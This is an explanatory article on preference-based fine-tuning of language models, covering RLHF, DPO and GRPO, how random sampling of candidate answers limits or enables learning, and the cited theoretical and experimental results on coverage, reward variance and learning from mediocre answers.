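# Chance and Candidate Answers in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning: Exploration, Sample Efficiency and Cost

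## How a language model is trained on ratings of its own answers

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chatbot. A language model that can already write fluent text produces answers to prompts, people or other models rate those answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to specify but easy to recognise, such as explaining something, summarising an article or giving advice.

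The judges can only rate answers that a model has already written, and researchers disagree about how much this limits the training.

### Why four answers to one prompt differ

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model answers it four times. The first answer explains briefly that air scatters blue light more than red. The second gives the same explanation but obscures it with formulas. The third gives a false explanation, that the sky reflects the sea. The fourth is friendly but contains almost no information. The answers differ, even though the model and the prompt stay the same, because the software makes a random draw to choose each word.

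A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The first word might be "Sunlight" with probability 0.60, "Air" with 0.30 and "Because" with 0.10. Every later probability depends on the tokens already drawn, so an unlikely first word can change the rest of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of 0.9, that exact text would appear less than once in a billion sampled answers, on average.

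A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 turns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Researchers often keep it at 1 while collecting answers for training and lower it for testing. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained at 1.0 and tested one of their two models at 0.6. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used the same two values.

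The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The starting model is the model as it was before preference training. A candidate is any sampled answer, whether or not anyone rates it.

### Thumbs, choices and the Bradley-Terry formula

The simplest label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Another common method is to show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, which produces a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, also describes finer scales, including an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, though developers have often reduced these ratings to a simple choice before training on them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels need a separate loss function because they don't involve a second answer.

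The "chosen" answer in a pair is the one the rater preferred, and it may still be bad. A rater who sees only the third and fourth answers about the sky has to pick between a falsehood and an empty pleasantry, and her pick is recorded as the chosen answer. Lambert stresses this point, and adds that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong.

To learn from choices, an algorithm needs a link between how good two answers are and how often people pick one over the other. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form, with r standing for the hidden reward, or quality, of an answer:

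P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Raters can therefore disagree or make mistakes without contradicting the model.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a rater saw two excellent answers or two dreadful ones. This is a limited problem for training, because Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy.

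### The standard pipeline

Later work follows or departs from the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote or helped supply example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which produced the starting model.

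For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but the pairs overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they had to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single item.

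The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Its loss on a preference pair comes straight from Bradley-Terry:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The finished reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those of other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy.

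The last step of training uses no new human ratings. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) nudges the policy towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. Labellers preferred the largest resulting InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

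Left alone, this last step would chase high scores wherever they lay, including places where the reward model is simply mistaken. The remedy is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Instead of the bare reward, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start pays a charge of β times 2.3. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so the charge was about 0.05 points of reward, which is mild. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. It is no longer universal. Lambert,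 in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that many teams who train reasoning models against automatic checkers have switched it off.

With the penalty in place, one can write down the policy that training aims at:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, three possible answers might have starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, with a reward of 1 for the rare one and 0 for the others. If β is 0.2, the rare answer's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability at the optimum is 60%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Coverage, the theorists' term for how much probability the starting model gives to near-optimal answers, therefore matters even in this ideal calculation. The formula gives only the optimum, and a real training run has to reach it by drawing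 samples.

### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the last formula also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy:

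loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the chosen answer then doubles in probability while the rejected one halves, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

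Standard DPO samples two answers per prompt from the starting model, and people label them once. This is offline training, because the answers come from a fixed model and the dataset never grows. In online training, the changing policy keeps generating new candidates, which receive new labels. Lanchantin and colleagues classify training by the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the candidates. Training is fully online with one update, offline with infinitely many, and semi-online with any number in between. InstructGPT was a hybrid, because most of its human comparisons used answers from the imitation-trained models, while the answers in the PPO stage came from the current policy.

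The difference is large in practice, at least when software rather than people rates the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same DPO loss both offline and online. On a set of 500 maths problems, where a program checks the answers, the model started at 47.4% correct. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, while the online and semi-online runs all reached between 57% and 59%. On open-ended instructions, where a reward model supplied the labels and GPT-4 judged the results, the win rate rose from 27% to 53% offline and to 83% online. A semi-online run that refreshed its candidates only every ten updates reached 82%, so fresh candidates helped even when they were slightly out of date.

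### One update by hand

PPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods. These methods draw an answer from the model, score it, and make that answer more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. The expected score is called the baseline and can be, for example, the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

In a simple example, the policy has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and C is the best. Each answer has an adjustable score, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the update for this case. The drawn answer's score changes by η · (1 − its probability) · (reward − baseline). Every other answer's score changes by −η · (its own probability) · (reward − baseline). The step size η is 1 here, far larger than in real training,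 so that the changes are easy to see.

If the model draws A, which happens 70% of the time, and A is rated 1 point above the baseline, A's score rises by 0.30, B's falls by 0.29 and C's falls by 0.01. Applying the softmax to the new scores gives the second row of the table. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.00% |
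| A drawn, 1 point above baseline | 80.6% | 18.5% | 0.84% |
| A drawn, 1 point below baseline | 56.6% | 42.3% | 1.10% |
| C drawn, 1 point above baseline | 58.8% | 36.7% | 4.55% |

The model didn't draw C in the second and third rows, so C's quality had no effect on its probability there. That probability still fell when A did well and rose when A did badly, because probabilities have to add up to one. Nearly all of the probability that A lost in the third row went to B, which was already the second most likely answer. C is directly reinforced only in the last row, where its probability more than quadruples in one step. But four draws include C at least once only about 4% of the time.

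Averaged over all possible draws, the rule pushes C upwards whenever C is better than the policy's average answer. The average push is proportional to C's own probability, so the rarer the good answer, the slower the climb. Training can also fail to find the best answer. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) simulated three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with the best one starting at a probability of about 0.6%. When the baseline was low, almost any option drawn counted as a success and became more likely to be drawn again, and some runs settled permanently on the second-best option. With a higher baseline, every run found the best one. These simulations used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much bigger steps on rare draws. For a two-option problem, the paper proved a convergence result in favour of the ordinary rule. It also proved that the failure disappears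 if every option keeps a large enough chance of being drawn.

Training applies the policy-gradient rule to a language model token by token. Unlike a table with three independent scores, the model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update on one answer also shifts others that use similar words or reasoning. Zhu and colleagues worked out the token-level version for maths problems with an automatic checker. If the policy writes a wrong "6" and receives a penalty, the scores of the tokens it did not draw, including the correct "7", rise in proportion to the probability they already had. An answer can therefore become more likely when others are penalised, provided that the model already gave it a reasonable probability.

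Current algorithms, most commonly GRPO (group relative policy optimization), usually draw a group of answers per prompt and use their average score as the baseline. If the four answers about the sky score 1.2, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.0, the average is 0.4, so the update makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. Four poor answers still produce an update towards the least poor, but there is no update when all four scores are identical, which happens often with right-or-wrong checkers. Lanchantin and colleagues report that roughly half of their maths samples dropped out of each batch because the candidates for a prompt were either all correct or all incorrect.

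### Two places where chance enters

The pipeline samples candidate answers twice, and chance has a different effect each time. The first sample determines which answers people rate. If none of them explains the sky clearly and correctly, the reward model has to extrapolate from comparisons between worse answers, and it may or may not give a good answer a high score when one appears later. The second sample determines which answers the policy is trained on. An answer that raters loved has no direct effect on the policy at this stage unless it, or something like it, is sampled again. The policy may also produce an answer better than any that people rated, and training on it can improve the policy if the reward model scores it correctly.

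The two draws also differ in that a person has to judge each candidate in the first, while candidates in the second require only computation. InstructGPT did not exploit this difference much. Its labellers ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 answers, and the reward model scored 256,000. Offline DPO has only the first draw, so the policy learns only from pairs fixed in advance.

This raises three questions. Does training improve a model only when a better answer happens to be among the candidates? How many candidates per prompt are worth drawing? How many labels and how much computation does the improvement take? Sample efficiency is the improvement per label, and sampling cost is the computation spent on drawing candidates.

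Researchers disagree about how much training depends on the answers the model happens to sample. Some think training can only reinforce answers the model already samples, so a good answer has to appear before the model can learn to give it. Others think comparisons between mediocre answers are enough, because the model can learn from them what makes one answer better than another and improve beyond any answer it was trained on. A third group argues against relying on the model's random sampling, which is called passive exploration. They favor directed exploration, which means deliberately producing or selecting the candidate answers whose labels should be most informative.

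## The case that training depends on sampling a good answer by chance

If none of the candidates is good, neither the raters nor the training algorithm has a good answer to work with. The case that training depends on luck is that a good answer can take a long time to appear, and the algorithm learns little until one does.

### How many draws a rare answer takes

Suppose each draw has the same probability p of producing a good answer. The chance that n independent draws produce no good answer is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this probability for a group of 16 candidates, along with the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one good answer.

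| Chance of a good answer per draw (p) | Chance that 16 draws contain one | Draws needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 14 |
| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/p. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An answer ten times as rare therefore takes about ten times as many draws. A better reward model doesn't reduce the number of draws, because it can only score an answer after the policy has written it. Three thousand draws per prompt may be practical when a program rates the answers, but not when a person does.

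### Why tied groups teach nothing

A group without a good answer might still be useful if the algorithm could learn something from the failures. With a right-or-wrong checker, GRPO can't. Its full formula divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The advantage, A_i, determines whether training pushes the probability of candidate i up or down, and how strongly. If one of 16 candidates is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the rewards have no effect on the policy. The same happens when all 16 are correct.

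*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers is tied, meaning all correct or all wrong, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that any one answer is correct. With 16 candidates, ties almost never happen at p = 0.5, but they make up 85% of groups at p = 0.01 and 98% at p = 0.001. The paper also proves that the average update for a prompt is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). This limit is highest at p = 0.5 and about 16 times lower at p = 0.001. Very easy prompts have the same problem because nearly all their answers are correct. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), tied groups are typical early in training, when all the answers are poor, and late in training, when they are all good.

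Avoiding tied groups speeds up training, as expected if they are useless. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small model to predict which maths questions would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, then trained mainly on those questions. On a collection of more than 3 million problems with an automatic checker, five language models trained this way matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

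Tied groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, can even hold the policy back when training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the updates and mostly kept the policy close to the starting model.

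Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether any of four algorithms could train a model that never samples a correct answer. They used a puzzle with an automatic checker. The model is given a list of connections that describes a star-shaped network and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the star has ten arms with ten nodes each, and the starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, never found the path. One algorithm was a close relative of GRPO, two gave credit for individual steps, and the fourth encouraged varied answers so that at least one might succeed. All four finished with a success rate of zero, even though the researchers ran the slower step-by-step methods for about five times as long.

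On an easier star with three arms of three nodes, the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four algorithms learned the task. The step-by-step methods need some successes because they score a partial answer by completing it several times and counting how often the result is correct. If every completion fails, every partial answer looks equally bad. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, but it clearly shows that methods designed for rare rewards can still depend on an occasional success.

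### When the scores differ, but only slightly

Exact ties occur mainly with right-or-wrong checkers. A reward model outputs a decimal number, so two different answers rarely get the same score, but their scores can be so close that training is very slow.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. For example, the four answers about the sky had scores of 1.2, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.0, with a variance of 0.465. A second reward model might score the same answers 0.408, 0.405, 0.391 and 0.396. It ranks them in the same order, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

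Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. By that measure, the second reward model's minimum training time is about 22 times as long. The result builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), which proves that the average update for a prompt is close to zero whenever the scores barely vary, however good or bad the answers are. This also applies to PPO, and optimisers that rescale updates don't solve the problem, because they rescale the batch's combined update, which prompts with more varied scores still dominate.

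If a good answer has probability p and earns 1, and every other answer earns 0, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is nearly p when p is small. The theorem therefore extends to language models the earlier point that reward rises more slowly when good answers are rarer. The proof assumes that each step uses the exact average update over all possible answers, so training would start slowly even with unlimited samples at every step.

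An accurate reward model can therefore also make training slow. Accuracy measures only how often the model ranks two answers correctly, and a model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long. They also prove that training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above all the others. Even then, the guaranteed training time is proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of that good answer. These proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate score for each answer.

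The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated scores from a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward, in place of human ratings. The researchers made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that preserved its ranking of answers but had a reward variance of only 0.111. They also trained reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. One of these ranked just 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the flattened copy than with the less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure combining variance and accuracy.

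The negative figure is partly due to including the artificially flattened model. Accuracy also became more important as training went on. In longer runs with the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. These runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel a uniform flattening like this one but can't help when a group's scores are all the same.

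### Coverage as a waiting time

Theorists summarise the rarity of good answers in a single number. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, between an answer's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the starting model:

C = max π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

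The optimal policy here is the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. A large coefficient C means poor coverage. In the earlier example with three answers, the rare good answer had a starting probability of 1% and an optimal probability of 60%, so C is 60. Foster and colleagues interpret C as roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before getting a high reward by chance. In the example, it takes 100 draws on average to get the good answer, which is the same order of magnitude as C.

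The KL penalty limits how large C can be. The optimal policy can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. If R_max is 1, this limit is 148 for β = 0.2, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and more than 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. A strong penalty keeps the best permitted policy close to the starting model, so there isn't much to discover. If the penalty is weak, the best policy may put almost all its probability on answers that the starting model practically never gives.

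### Two answers and 134,000 rounds

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to prove that passive exploration can fail. The example has one prompt and two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The starting model gives A with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)) and otherwise gives B. The algorithm can choose only the starting model or the optimal policy.

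Online DPO begins with the initial model. In each round, it samples two answers from its current policy, a rater compares them, and the algorithm adds the pair to the dataset. It then selects whichever of the two policies has the lower DPO loss on all the pairs so far.

Because A is so rare, both answers are almost always B. When both answers are B, the two terms in the DPO loss cancel and the loss is log 2 for either policy. The two policies therefore remain tied however many such pairs are collected. In the proof, ties go to the starting model, so the next round begins where the last one did.

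A appears in a given round with probability of at most 2ε. Over 1/(2ε) rounds, which is ½ · exp(1/(8β)), there is still a chance of about 37% that A never appears at all. The number of rounds rises steeply as β falls:

| β | Starting probability of A | Rounds that can pass without A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | about 134,000 |

These values of β are realistic. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1, although the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

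The delay in the table comes from the rarity of A, which the example ties to β, and not from the weak penalty itself. Moving all the probability to A gives a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε), which is exactly ⅛ for every β in the table. The reward rises by at least ¼, so the net gain is always at least ⅛. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a much rarer answer can still be worth reaching.

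Xie and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to offline DPO and to versions that draw a large batch from each policy. Fresh answers usually give online training its advantage, but they don't help here because the policy never changes.

### Fewer labels, but the same search

The two-answer example is one case of a more general limit. Foster and colleagues conclude that online DPO with passive exploration can need a number of labels proportional to the smaller of C and exp(R_max/β).

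Directed exploration can remove this requirement. For example, with the exploration bonus that Xie and colleagues add to DPO, the number of labels needed grows roughly as d²/ε², where d is the number of features that describe an answer and ε is now the acceptable shortfall in reward. The formula doesn't include C, so the number of labels no longer depends on how rare good answers are under the starting model.

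Foster and colleagues analyse algorithms that can learn about an answer only by having a model generate it. Such an algorithm may sample from the starting model or from any other policy in the class it is training, and it may choose which answers to send for labelling. They prove that, in the worst case, it still has to generate a number of answers proportional to C, up to a ceiling that grows exponentially with 1/β. The only exception is an algorithm that labels at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

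The proof uses a problem with a single high-reward answer. A policy is unlikely to produce that answer unless its parameters already point almost exactly in the right direction. An algorithm must either search through parameter settings, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features, or keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears. Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm that needs a number of labels independent of C and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C. Carefully selecting which answers to label can therefore spare raters from reading thousands of bad ones, but a model still has to generate them.

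Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for tasks where an automatic checker accepts one correct answer. If the starting model gives that answer with probability α, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the starting model is no better than random guessing, the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, 20 steps with two options each give about a million possible answers. A learned reward model doesn't help, because the algorithm has to query it just as often.

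Feedback on each step helps. If the checker can confirm every step as the model writes it, the number of checks grows with the number of steps times the number of options per step. In this example, with 20 steps and two options each, that means about 40 checks instead of a million. The model still has to find each correct step by chance, but it no longer has to get all 20 right at once.

### How far the worst cases reach

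A worst-case theorem proves that an algorithm fails on some problem, but not necessarily on one like explaining why the sky is blue. Foster and colleagues, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, also simplify the model, in effect training only the last layer of a network and keeping the others fixed.

Passive exploration often works well in practice, including in Xie and colleagues' own experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds using ordinary DPO without an exploration bonus, and a preference model supplied the labels. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges the answers, rose from 9% to 27%. They set β to 0.1, for which the formula from the two-answer example gives a delay of fewer than two rounds.

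Kim and colleagues object that the two-answer argument covers only the period before learning starts. They agree that the first batch of labels has to be about as large as the coverage coefficient, C, though their version compares the features of answers instead of the probabilities of single answers and can be much smaller. After that, each update moves the policy closer to the optimum, so good answers become more common, finding them depends less on chance, and the next batch is more informative. They prove that online DPO needs about C · ln(R/ε) or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger, while offline training needs at least about C/ε². Here ε is the remaining error and R is a bound on how far the optimum can be from the starting model. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, online training needs about 39,000 labels and offline training needs about a million, ignoring constant factors.

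*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives similar theoretical support for doing without exploration bonuses. It proves that an algorithm can learn efficiently from a fixed dataset by following its current best estimates. That guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant answers, so it doesn't apply to the cases that worry Xie and colleagues.

More basically, the two-answer example leaves no room for generalisation. Its only comparison between bad answers is B against itself, from which the model can't learn anything. A real model's mediocre answers differ from one another, and because all its answers share parameters, a label on two of them can also affect better answers and other prompts. Rare good answers can have the same effect. If p is 0.001 on each of 31,000 prompts, about as many as InstructGPT used for PPO, then 16 draws per prompt will produce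 a good answer for roughly 490 of them. Which prompts these are is a matter of chance, but their number is fairly predictable, and what the model learns from them may raise p on the rest.

Prakash and Buvanesh observed this kind of transfer in the puzzle on which all four algorithms had failed. They changed only the training data, mixing in an equal number of stars with five arms of five nodes each, which the starting model could sometimes solve. The model then learned the ten-arm version too. Another copy of the model, trained only on the five-arm stars, solved about 65% of the ten-arm ones.

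However, the easier problems helped only if they required the right skill. When the additional stars had only two arms, the model learned to check two branches and then stop. When the arms were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list instead of backtracking. It did not solve the harder puzzle in either case. Even the successful run relied on the starting model getting some of the easier puzzles right by chance.

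The calculations with p also assume a clear line between good and bad answers. That assumption fits a maths problem with one correct result better than it fits an explanation or a summary. Among 16 explanations of why the sky is blue, one is usually a little better than the rest, even if none is excellent. The chance of drawing an answer slightly better than the policy's average is therefore high on most open-ended prompts, and it stays high as the average improves. The argument from chance is strongest for tasks where an answer gets no reward unless it is completely right.

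## The case that ratings of mediocre answers are enough

The second view is that small differences between mediocre candidates are enough for training. Its supporters point to three ways a model can improve even if no rater has seen an excellent answer. A reward model can generalize from poor answers to better ones. A preference pair can provide a direction in which to adjust the policy. Small improvements can add up when each round of candidates comes from an improved policy.

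### Scoring an answer that nobody rated

Suppose raters never see a good explanation of why the sky is blue. They see one answer that is correct but obscure, one that is clear but false, and one that is both false and obscure. They prefer the correct but obscure answer to the worst one 88% of the time, and the clear but false answer to the worst one 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, correctness is worth 2 points and clarity 1.

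If the reward model adds these points together, it scores a correct and clear answer 1 point above the best answer that anyone rated. The policy still has to produce that answer before it can learn from it, but no person has to read the failed attempts.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned to reward the right qualities. If the correct answers in the data were also the longest, the model might have learned to reward length instead, and the same calculation would favour long-winded answers.

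### A backflip learned from random movement

In the best-known early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. Its policy began as a neural network with random settings, so its first movements were random. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and chose the better clip in each pair. About a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. Those clips were very unlikely to show a backflip, so the researcher must have started by choosing between failed attempts.

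The robot then practised to increase its predicted reward. Meanwhile, the software sent new pairs of clips to the rater and trained a reward model on all the rater's choices so far, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

Comparisons can even work better than an exact score. In the Atari driving game Enduro, the player scores by passing other cars. This rarely happens in random play, so a standard algorithm trained on the real score made little progress. Human raters preferred clips in which the agent came closer to passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score.

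*Preference Transformer* (2023) later used fewer labels to teach a harder trick, training Hopper to do double backflips with 300 human comparisons. Its reward model took the preceding movements into account. A reward model that looked at each moment separately failed because it couldn't count the rotations.

Early comparisons weren't enough by themselves. In a test with simulated raters, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which made rallies very long. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips and needed new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

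Robot movement is also a favourable case because raters can see partial progress. Half a backflip looks more like a backflip than a fall does. In a maths problem, by contrast, a more convincing wrong answer may be no closer to the solution.

### Three bold sections against two

DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy may still learn a direction for improvement from preference pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even if both are worse than its own.

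The researchers first tested this by counting the bold section headings in an answer. When asked to include bold sections, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced 5.9 on average. They built a dataset of about 16,000 examples and trained copies of the model on answers with a fixed number of sections. Some copies learned to imitate the answers, while others were trained with DPO.

| Training method | Answers in the training data | Sections per answer afterwards |
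|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section answers reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected, since it already wrote about six. Training it to prefer three sections to two increased the number almost fourteenfold. The last two rows are controls. Reversing the preference reduced the number of sections, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged, so the increase came from the difference between the answers and not from DPO itself.

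However, an answer with 81 bold sections isn't useful. In one example, the trained model turned nearly every word into its own heading. The pairs are consistent with a rater who always wants more headings, but also with one who thinks three is ideal. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so these pairs don't determine how many headings is too many. The experiment shows that a model can follow a preference far beyond its training data, whether or not the result is useful.

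### Weak answers for a stronger student

Geng and colleagues then tested general ability. They took UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models with quality scores from GPT-4, and removed answers from every model that roughly matched or outperformed the 3-billion-parameter Llama. DPO on the remaining pairs raised that Llama's average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while imitating the chosen answers lowered it to 54.0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO and fell to 56.1 with imitation.

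A stricter test used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as the chosen ones and the smaller model's answers as the rejected ones. The larger model's average score rose by 0.4 points, a small gain that can't have come from copying better answers, since the chosen answers were its own. When the researchers reversed the pairs, its average fell by 0.7 points.

The most practical test used Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chatbots. The original recipe uses answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these with answers from two small Qwen models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. No judge checked the pairs, although GPT-4o later agreed with 80.5% of the choices. An 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks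 before this training reached 63.0 with the original data and 63.4 with the Qwen pairs.

This result is less surprising because the student may have learned some maths simply by copying the larger Qwen model's better answers. That model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but it solved 63.1% of the problems in a difficult maths benchmark, compared with the student's 31.2%. Training on even weaker pairs provides a clearer case. In these pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on grade-school maths problems, while the student rose from 76.0% to 79.8%.

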